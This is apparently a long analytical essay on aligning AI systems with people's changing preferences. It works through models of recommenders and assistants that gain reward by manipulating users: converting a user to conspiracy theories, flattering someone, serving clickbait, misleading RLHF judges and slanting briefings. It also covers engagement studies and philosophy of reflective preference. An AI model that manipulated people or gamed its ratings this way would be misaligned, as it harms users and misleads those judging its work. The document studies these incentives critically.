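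Bob's scores show when such influence begins to pay. Converting him costs 100 points on the first day and earns 100 on each later day, while leaving him alone earns 10 a day. Over *n* days, converting him pays if

$$-100 + 100(n-1) > 10n$$

| Days | Total if the system converts Bob | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

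From the third day on, influence has paid for itself, although Bob objected to it when it happened.

A defender of real-time reward might reply that if the scores are correct, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and the example only seems wrong because most people dislike conspiracy theories. This reply assumes that his scores can be added across days and that a point means the same in both states of mind. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob also could not protect himself by giving more extreme scores. If he gave the first day −1,000 to stop the system from converting him, his converted self could give each later day 1,000 to make sure that it did, and both could keep making their scores more extreme.

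Another of their examples is a stronger objection to maximizing real-time reward, because both versions of the person agree about which action is better. To illustrate the numbers, suppose a man uses an AI assistant. In an ordinary mood he gives a plain answer 5 points and a flattering one 0. In a cheerful mood he gives them 25 and 20, so he rates plain answers 5 points higher in both moods. Flattery makes him cheerful for the next answer, and a plain answer returns him to his ordinary mood. If he starts in his ordinary mood, three plain answers earn 15 points, but two flattering answers followed by a plain one earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An assistant that maximizes his real-time reward therefore flatters him until the last answer, even though he prefers plain answers in both moods.

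### Final reward and persuading the judge

People often understand a choice better afterwards. A child who hated practising the piano may be glad at twenty that her teacher insisted. Aligning to final reward gives all the weight to this later view. That is reasonable if the person's judgement has improved, but dangerous if the AI system has changed that judgement.

Under final reward, Bob's recommender gets more reward for influencing him from the first day. If it shows him conspiracy theories, the conspiracy theorist he becomes rates that day 100. If it leaves him alone, he keeps his ordinary preferences and rates the day 10. Final reward leaves out his objection on the first day, which real-time reward at least included. Alice's assistant had the same incentive when it soothed her worries about her health, since she was satisfied in the end.

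In RLHF, judges compare answers after reading them, so a system can earn a high score either by writing a better answer or by making the judge think it has. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways to do the second. These tactics probably affect the judge's beliefs more than her preferences. A judge who spends two minutes on an answer about tax law is unlikely to change what she wants from such answers, but she could easily be misled about whether this one is correct. The incentive to change preferences is more worrying when a person rates an assistant after using it for months.

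### One-step reward and clickbait

If influencing people increases a system's reward by raising their later ratings, developers could try training the system to ignore those ratings. This works for Bob, because converting him loses 100 points on the first day and the later gain would not count. It fails for clickbait, which is rewarded immediately.

Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher rating at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. Suppose a user who trusts the feed gives 5 points to news and 8 to clickbait, but after any clickbait she permanently loses that trust and gives 2 to news and 0 to clickbait. A system that maximizes only the next rating shows clickbait first and news from then on, which earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points over ten items. Ten news items would have earned 50. The best ten-item plan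 is nine news items and then one of clickbait, for 53 points, because losing her trust after the last item doesn't lower the total. If the system makes a new ten-item plan before every item, it always shows news, because each plan puts clickbait tenth and is replaced after its first item.

The objectives lead to the following policies in the three main examples. Bob begins in his ordinary state, and the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under one-step reward.

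| Objective | Bob | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him to be a poet | Always show clickbait |
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Show news until the last item, then clickbait |
| Final reward | Convert him | Encourage him, but stop at the last step | Always show news |
| One-step reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him to be a poet | Show clickbait until the user loses trust |

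Without encouragement, Derek gives up poetry and then dreams of being a poet again. Final reward therefore has an odd result: the system does best if it stops encouraging him just before the end, so that he rates his years as a poet when he again wants to be one.

Most people would probably want all three left alone, with news in the feed. No objective in the table fully achieves that. Real-time reward comes closest in two of the examples but does badly in the third, so a developer can't choose safely among these objectives without knowing which kind of case the system will face.

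### How far ahead the system plans

The number of steps that a system plans for, its horizon, affects influence incentives in three ways, according to Carroll and colleagues:

- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 30 conversations to change someone's mind, a system trained on series of ten conversations can't learn to do it.
- A longer horizon can make influence worthwhile, because the system has time to recover its cost. Bob's recommender needs three days.
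- A longer horizon can also reveal that influence is a mistake, as with clickbait, because the later costs now count.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer, and these effects explain why both sides could find examples. As the horizon lengthens, the same influence can even go from bad for the system to good and back to bad. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. Influence scores less than doing nothing for horizons of two to five steps, more for six to fifteen, and less again from sixteen on.

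Real systems may be able to influence users in several ways at once. YouTube explored optimizing over longer horizons, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to remove clickbait could also be long enough for a recommender to learn how to form addictive habits in users. Whether commercial recommenders learn such strategies is an open question.

A system can also plan further ahead than it seems to. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose each one by the predicted watch time of the whole session, which depends on the videos that come next. If a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results and the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy a long-horizon planner would choose.

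For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers cases with finitely many states, no chance events and two possible reward functions, where one action that the system can reach changes the person permanently. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, q)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation *s* and state of mind *q*. Let $(s_0, q_0)$ be the start, $(s', q')$ the position just after the change, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never make the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

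$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', q') - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, q_0) > \varepsilon$$

If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the original person ever could, and the horizon *H* is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person.

In the proof, the system loses a fixed number of points by reaching and making the change. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss, however large. Bob doesn't quite meet the conditions, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. If his converted self gave each day only 11 points instead of 100, converting him would still produce a net gain from the 112th day.

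The theorem's condition compares only the sizes of ratings, so the incentive to influence a person is the same whether the change makes them wiser or just easier to please. The theorem applies equally to a tutor whose pupil would come to love mathematics, so it doesn't show that the influence is bad.

### Engagement and satisfaction

The discussion so far has assumed that people's ratings reflect their preferences. But platforms mostly use clicks, viewing time and other signs of engagement, and a person can engage with something she doesn't want even if her preferences never change.

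*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a thoughtful side, which decides whether to visit the platform. The model treats the thoughtful side's preferences as her real ones.

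Let *v* be the average value of an item to her thoughtful side while she still wants more, and *W* what the same time would be worth elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *k* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that an item makes her go on to the next one by impulse, whether or not she wants it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call *p* the moreishness of the content. Her expected benefit *S* from a visit and the expected number of items *T* are

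$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-k} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-k} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she consumes afterwards by impulse. If *S* would be negative, she stays away. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *k* is 0.9:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
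| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, a user's visits get longer until the user suddenly quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. This is because visit length *T* keeps rising with moreishness *p* as long as the user's benefit *S* is positive.

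Longer visits can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at zero and *k* rises to 0.933, because the content stays interesting for longer, the user again consumes 15 items per visit, but her benefit is 7.5. The company sees 15 items in both cases. In this model, it wants to serve its users but fails because it treats their behaviour as their preferences.

The model assumes that the user's thoughtful side is right, but someone who enjoys an idle evening of watching videos might disagree. It also assumes that the user's tastes are fixed. The model shows how engagement and benefit could diverge, but we need data to measure how much they do.

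*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) uses data collected from 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Each user was asked about the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the newest-first feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so the extra time seems to be a poor measure of how much they value what they see.

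In a later and longer field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. The extra engagement may still have been worth something to them, since a general question about life satisfaction may miss the effects of a better or worse feed.

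The same switch moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the newest-first feed, showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and users kept following them after switching it off. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, treating a user's list of followed accounts as her revealed preference means counting choices that the algorithm helped to produce. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the newest-first feed in their study also comes from such lists.

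Totals of behaviour can also mislead because they depend on how much people see as well as what they like. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment in which users shared less toxic content, more because they viewed fewer posts than because they became less likely to share toxic ones. A company that counted only toxic shares might have concluded that its users' tastes had improved.

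Behaviour can also stay the same when people's experience changes. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Hiding offensive content didn't lead people to take part more, visit more often or write less offensive content themselves. Engagement alone would suggest that users were indifferent to the offensive posts, but people can dislike such posts without leaving the site because of them.

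### The case against asking people instead

Defenders of revealed preferences can reply that what people say is unreliable too. People lose nothing by telling a researcher that they prefer serious journalism, and they may say so because it sounds good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked participants to design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose better sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But this method removes only part of the problem, since people may be more high-minded about a stranger's reading than about their own. The researchers also left out the four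 people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared an ordinary feed with one built from their stated wishes. When the wishes came from an interview, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the ordinary one. When they came from a structured form, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that used only the form might have concluded that asking people what they want doesn't improve their feeds.

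Stated preferences also don't always lead to a feed that people would defend in public. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a larger selection might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed.

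These objections justify using both kinds of evidence, but not assuming that clicks show what people want. Nora's behaviour probably predicts whether she will finish a video better than her answers do, but her answers are the better guide to whether she is glad she did. Platforms rarely have many such answers, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data could help a company distinguish content people value from content that is only hard to stop watching.

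Asking doesn't settle which date should count, though. Alice stated both of her preferences in plain words, and to the same assistant.

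## Aligning to what people would want on reflection

Alice made her first request with her health in mind, and she may just have been hungry when she made the second. People who side with the first request probably do so because it seems better considered.

A system that served Alice's reflective preferences could ignore her cravings without putting anyone else's opinion in place of hers. But philosophers have described reflective preferences in several ways, and whether Alice would want the burger on reflection can depend on which description is used.

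### Wanting to want, and wanting with full information

The simplest version uses the wishes Alice already has about her own desires, rather than those of an imaginary Alice. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. He compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One wishes that his desire to stop would win, and the other is content with his craving. They may take the drug equally often, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour. Alice was like the unwilling addict when she made her first request, because she wanted one of her desires to override another. An assistant can learn about such a wish by asking her. However, Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and it's unclear why it should outrank the rest. Alice's wish to resist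 burgers, for example, might come from a crash diet that all her friends are trying.

Other philosophers appeal to someone better informed. The ideal observer in Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) knows every non-moral fact, imagines them all vividly, and has no personal stake. Firth used this observer to define right and wrong, so his theory barely applies to Alice's dinner. Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, started from the actual person, quirks included. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind.

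Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The difference between taking an informed person's advice and adopting her desires matters because a fully informed Alice would have no use for a blood test whose result she already knew, but she would want the actual Alice to have one.

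Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied the idea to everyone at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky described three ways in which extrapolation can go badly:

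- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.

| Version | Who judges | Verdict on Alice's burger |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Alice as she is | No, if she still wishes that she could resist it |
| Firth | An impartial observer | Probably none, unless her dinner affects other people |
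| Brandt | Alice after facing the facts repeatedly | Yes, if she still wants it after picturing its effects |
| Railton | A fully informed Alice, advising the actual one | Perhaps yes, if refusing would make her abandon her diet altogether |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity, after extrapolation | Perhaps that Alice should decide for herself |

### Whether reflection removes error, impulse and manipulation

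Hardly anyone disputes that people often want things because they are misinformed, in a hurry or under someone's influence. Defenders of reflective preferences argue that careful, informed thought removes these causes and leaves the person's own view, and that an assistant should serve this view even when the person asks for something else.

The claim about removing bad causes is most convincing for errors of fact. If Lonnie learns what milk will do to him, he'll stop wanting it, and nobody would say he had been manipulated.

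People also decide differently when they have time to think. Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Giving Stated Preference Respondents "Time to Think"*, asked people in four countries whether they would buy hypothetical vaccines at various prices. Some answered during the interview and others had a night to consider. Those who had the night were willing to pay about 40% less on average and were more certain of their answers. People often overstate what they would pay, so the lower figures may well be more accurate. But most of those with extra time consulted their spouse or family, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of private thought.

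Thinking can also introduce errors. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 among students who only tasted and rated the jams, and 0.11 among those who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who analyse their reasons focus on the ones that are easy to put into words. The study was small and only about jam, but an assistant that asks Nora to justify her choice of coat could have the same effect, leading her to choose one for features that are easy to name, such as its pockets.

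Manipulation is the hardest of the three to remove, because it can damage the abilities that reflection relies on. Bob's recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If he has only picked up false beliefs, the facts may change his mind. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with an AI model lowered people's belief in their chosen conspiracy theories by about 20%. But if the recommender has also changed which sources Bob trusts, he'll judge the facts by those sources, and careful thought could make him surer of his mistake. Similarly, Charlie, the therapy chatbot user, has unhealthy patterns of thought, and more thinking might just produce more of them.

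A defender can fairly reply that neither man is reflecting under the right conditions, which should include sound sources and a calm mind. But then much of the outcome depends on the conditions, and someone has to choose them. *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that this choice threatens to be circular. If we choose the conditions using Bob's present values, we may end up with conspiracy websites as his sources. If we use his reflective values, we must already know the values that his reflection was supposed to reveal.

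### One verdict or several

Even under good conditions, a person might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose Alice is wondering whether to keep her strict diet. Let *v* run from 0 (give it up) to 1 (keep it), and suppose she starts at 0.5. She hears one argument for the diet, which has *a* = 1, and an equally good argument against it, which has *a* = 0. Each argument moves her halfway from her current view to its conclusion:

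$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - v)$$

If she hears the argument for the diet first, she moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so she gives it up. If she hears the argument against it first, she moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she keeps it. Thinking for longer doesn't settle the question, because if she keeps going over the two arguments in turn, she ends up alternating between about 0.67 and 0.33 and changes her mind every time.

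A small change in how she reflects reverses the effect of order. Suppose she stops listening as soon as *v* is above 0.7 or below 0.3. The first argument then takes her past one of these points, so she keeps the diet if she hears the case for it first. Order stops mattering if the *n*th argument moves her only 1/*n* of the way to its conclusion, because *v* is then the average of all the arguments' conclusions. But that average is 0.5 here, which leaves her undecided.

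In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked professional philosophers and other academics about moral puzzles, including whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as those of the other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of a case didn't reduce the effect. An earlier study by the same researchers found that the order of cases also changed which general principles philosophers went on to endorse. A delay in a questionnaire is far shorter than the years of thought that theorists of ideal reflection have in mind, but it's closer to what an AI assistant could realistically offer.

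One could object that real arguments are rarely equally good, and that a strong one should persuade people whatever order they hear the arguments in. That seems right for disputes about facts, such as what a diet does to blood pressure, but it is less clear for disputes about how much pleasure to give up for a longer life.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) raises a related problem. To compare life in a convent with life as a touring musician, Alice would need to know what each is like. But she can't experience the convent as a lifelong nun would if she remembers being on tour, and living one life first may change how she reacts to the other. Sobel considers letting her forget each life before she tries the next, then giving back all her memories at once. He doubts that one person could take them all in and still compare the two lives properly.

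When reflection could lead to several verdicts, a system could act only on what they have in common, as Yudkowsky proposed for humanity. Suppose one order of arguments leads Alice to rank salad above a burger and a burger above skipping dinner. Another order leads her to rank the burger first, then the salad, then skipping dinner. Both put skipping dinner last, so the system can rule that out, but it can't choose between the salad and the burger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend partial orders, which are rankings with gaps in them, for people whose preferences are incomplete. A partial order is probably the most accurate way to represent the results of reflection, but it will often leave unranked the options that Alice most needs help choosing between.

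### Why the actual person should listen

Even if reflection led to one verdict, the actual person might still ask why she should obey it. Sobel suggests that a fully informed self might see the actual person's limited life much as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Railton's version asks what the informed self would want if she were about to be in the actual person's position. This prevents the informed self from simply recommending her own pleasures, but it doesn't guarantee that she'll sympathize with the actual person.

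*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) argues that taking in so much information would change someone's personality and concerns. An Alice who has vividly experienced thousands of lives might care about very different things from the Alice who is ordering dinner. Calling the informed version "Alice" doesn't explain why her opinion should count for more than a well-informed stranger's.

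Carlsmith had leaned towards the view that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value. In his essay, he settles on the more modest view that people can make mistakes by the standards of what they already care about, and can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical selves. But they can't avoid that choice by waiting for an ideal self to tell them who to be, a problem he calls passivity.

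Defenders' best reply is to idealize less. Alice might accept that a version of herself who has slept well and read the relevant medical advice is a better judge than she is at eleven at night. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance is short, because someone could explain the verdict to her and she would probably agree. This modest idealization seems to keep most of the authority of her own judgement. But it can't be relied on to correct deep mistakes in her values, since she would still have them the next morning.

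### Nora thinks about her coat

On reflection, Nora, the coat buyer, would learn that she turns against a colour because the people she meets change what they wear, well before her coat wears out. She could decide that this is silly and stop following fashion, or that she likes fitting in but has been going about it badly. If she bought one coat in each colour, she could always wear the colour she preferred at the time. Each coat would get about half the wear and might last nearly twice as long, so the long-run cost could be about the same. The facts about her past don't favour either conclusion. She might give up fashion after vividly imagining her years of regret, or buy the second coat after vividly imagining parties where she fits in. On some days she might want to want less approval, but this second-order desire, of the kind Frankfurt describes, may not last either.

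Whichever she chooses, her verdict is a judgement about her wish to fit in. It isn't the wish itself, which may be more lasting.

In the earlier example from Pesendorfer's model of status-seekers, a high type does better by buying the new design than by refusing it, but would do better still under a ban. So on reflection she should want her shopping assistant to buy the design and her government to ban it. The assistant can act only on the first preference. A company that runs a whole marketplace might be able to act on the second, although its users' purchases wouldn't show that they wanted it to.

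Reflection can also follow fashion. A careful American dieter would probably have concluded in 1995 that she should eat less fat, and might well have concluded in 2004 that she should eat less bread. Both conclusions drew on what informed people were saying at the time. Full information, including the truth about nutrition and the history of dietary fads, could settle the questions about fat and bread. It would help less with deciding how much a slim figure matters, because there may be no fact to discover and the arguments that occur to someone are partly the ones in circulation. Researchers could look for such fashions by repeating the same reflective exercise with new people every few years. If a conclusion became common, faded and returned while the relevant facts stayed the same, reflection would be following a cycle too.

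### What deliberation does in experiments

Most experiments on deliberation concern politics, and they mainly involve groups. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and have them talk in moderated small groups and question experts. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after.

Such discussions don't generally make people think alike. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin et al., 2022) examined 21 Deliberative Polls, with 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. It found little routine or strong tendency for group members to converge, move towards an extreme, or adopt the views of socially advantaged members.

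Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) got a very different result in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs participants more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, while the gap between the cities grew.

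The mix of participants, the moderators and the briefing material probably explain much of the difference. Two well-meaning forms of deliberation can therefore push the same person in different directions. Most AI assistants talk to one person at a time, so their conversations lack that mix of participants.

Deliberation may do more to organize disagreement than to remove it. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked at how people in Deliberative Polls ranked policy options. Rankings are single-peaked if the options fit on one line, such as from left to right, and each person likes options less the further they are from her favourite. This matters because a majority can have intransitive preferences even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three voters have these rankings, best first:

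| Voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Before deliberation, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Afterwards, all three rankings are single-peaked along the line A–B–C, and a majority prefers B to each of the others, even though the voters still have three different favourites. List and colleagues found that actual rankings moved closer to single-peakedness after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues, although agreement about which policy was best didn't generally increase. So deliberation can reduce cycles in a group's preferences at one moment. List and colleagues didn't test whether it slows cycles over time, like the one in Nora's taste in coats.

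For individual choices, the evidence on stability is more limited. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices, then pointed out inconsistencies and let the students revise their choices. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all the standard rules of rational choice. But pointing out an inconsistency may suggest to people that they ought to remove it, and consistency on one afternoon doesn't show that a preference will last for years. The vaccine study found that a night's thought made people more certain, but that doesn't show their preferences will last either.

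### Predicting reflection and prompting it

An AI system could use reflective preferences in two ways. It could predict what Alice would conclude if she thought carefully, and act on the prediction. Or it could prompt her to think, for example by reminding her of her earlier request, and then do what she decides.

Predicting what an ideal Alice would want doesn't require changing Alice, but it gives her little protection against the system's mistakes. If the assistant refuses the burger because it predicts that an ideal Alice would refuse it, the actual Alice can't call on that ideal self to show that the prediction is wrong. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues doesn't help, because it includes only states of mind that some policy of the system could bring about, and no policy can bring about an Alice who knows everything.

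Researchers could test predictions of more modest reflection by having a system record its predictions in advance, then having people deliberate without its help and comparing the results. The test would be only as good as the procedure for deliberating, and two reasonable procedures might disagree. Suppose they lead to opposite yes-or-no verdicts for 20% of people. A single prediction for each of those people can match only one verdict, so even the best possible predictor would be right at most 90% of the time on average across the two procedures. Better technology couldn't remove the remaining 10% error, because it comes from the disagreement between the procedures.

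Prompting leaves the final judgment to Alice, but the system influences that judgment when it informs, summarizes and argues, because it chooses which facts she sees, in what order, and how long to spend on each. In the example with two equally good arguments, the order in which they were presented determined the verdict.

This influence becomes an incentive if developers reward the system for satisfying the verdict. Let *h* be the briefing that the assistant gives Alice, *V*(*h*) the verdict she reaches after it, and *a* what the assistant then does. If it chooses both *h* and *a*, it will look for the pair that maximizes

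$$R_{V(h)}(a)$$

Suppose that after a balanced briefing, Alice decides to stick to her diet, which is hard to help with, and rates the assistant's best efforts at 6. After a briefing that dwells on how little one burger matters, she decides to relax and rates prompt delivery at 9. The assistant gets a higher rating by giving her the second briefing, even if every sentence in it is true. Final reward, where only a person's last view counts, creates the same incentive. It may be harder to notice here because Alice has thought it over and the decision feels like her own.

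Developers could weaken the incentive by separating the two jobs. They could reward the briefing assistant for how well Alice answers factual questions about the issue afterwards, and not for what she decides. The briefing would still influence her. To measure this influence, researchers could randomly assign people to briefings written by different assistants and judged fair by independent readers. If 60% of people kept their diet after one briefing and 45% after another, the choice of briefing would have changed the decision of at least 15% of people. Equal percentages wouldn't rule out influence, because the briefings could have swayed people in opposite directions.

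One existing system both predicts people's preferences and prompts them to reflect. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, trained a language model to mediate between people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants wrote their opinions, and the model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The participants then criticized the winning statement, and the model revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were often less divided afterwards.

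People in this study could reject the predictions, so it is a better model for an assistant than guessing without checking. But some of the agreement may come from the mediator's wording. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased than the human ones, which is reassuring, but a skilful summary could still win people over to a view they wouldn't have reached by talking among themselves.

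### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers now mention reflection in documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It uses reflection mainly to judge when people rely on Claude too much. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can write it for her, but it's different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills.

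Askell and colleagues don't let Claude treat this standard as permission to overrule people. They ask it to consider what users want right now, the goals behind the request, and users' long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. They warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. To judge what is good for people without imposing its own view, Claude can draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, people generally regard flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralizing as disrespectful.

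This is a modest form of idealization, and it suits the coding example well. It will be harder to apply to someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Under the constitution, Claude should give her that support and show that it cares about her having other sources of it. After a year of such conversations, they will have partly shaped her view of whether she relies on Claude too much. Anthropic could learn more by having volunteers stop for a month and then asking what they think of their earlier use, but their answers would still depend on habits formed during the first year.

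On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions run out. Under the revised Spec, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should also use past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone intends, and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

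The Spec is more explicit than the constitution about predicting what users would want on reflection and prompting them to reflect. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked and help him think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of his decision as a decision he has already made. OpenAI warns in the passage that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants risks paternalism, and that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful when the user hasn't foreseen the situation.

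That seems the right default for the email, because a reminder takes the user only a few seconds to read or ignore, and sending the email can't be undone. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give models little help with difficult cases. How often a model prompts people, and about what, also matters. An assistant that asked the user to reconsider only purchases from a rival's shop would change what he bought, even though he still made every decision.

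Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

Alice's request would be a good case to send in. If instructions are the clearest signal of what she values, she has given two, and in the first she told the assistant how to treat the second. An assistant with a memory could remind her of what she said and ask whether she still means it. She may answer that she has thought about it, has had a terrible day, and would like the burger. Or she may thank it and order the salad. The assistant could then follow her answer, but she had first asked it not to give her that choice.

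## Aligning to stable values beneath changing tastes

In Matsuyama's model, Nora's preference for blue or red reverses every couple of years, while her wish to match the people around her never changes. An AI system could try to serve that wish directly by choosing whichever colour best matched them at the time. Whether this approach would work more generally depends on how often changing tastes come from a constant wish.

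In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) took the extreme position that stable preferences nearly always lie beneath apparent changes in taste. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. To make this plausible, they separated what people buy from what people want. A concertgoer, for example, uses tickets, time and knowledge to produce something he wants, the enjoyment of music. The cost of producing that enjoyment, called its shadow price, differs between people and changes as they gain experience.

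### Music, heroin and habit

The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same and he gets better at listening. In a simple version of their model, he produces an amount of appreciation *M* from his skill *S* and the hours *t* that he spends:

$$M = S\,t$$

If an hour of his time is worth *w*, each unit of appreciation costs him *w*/*S*. He can also deduct *A*, the value of the practice he gets for later listening, so the shadow price is

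$$\pi = \frac{w}{S} - A$$

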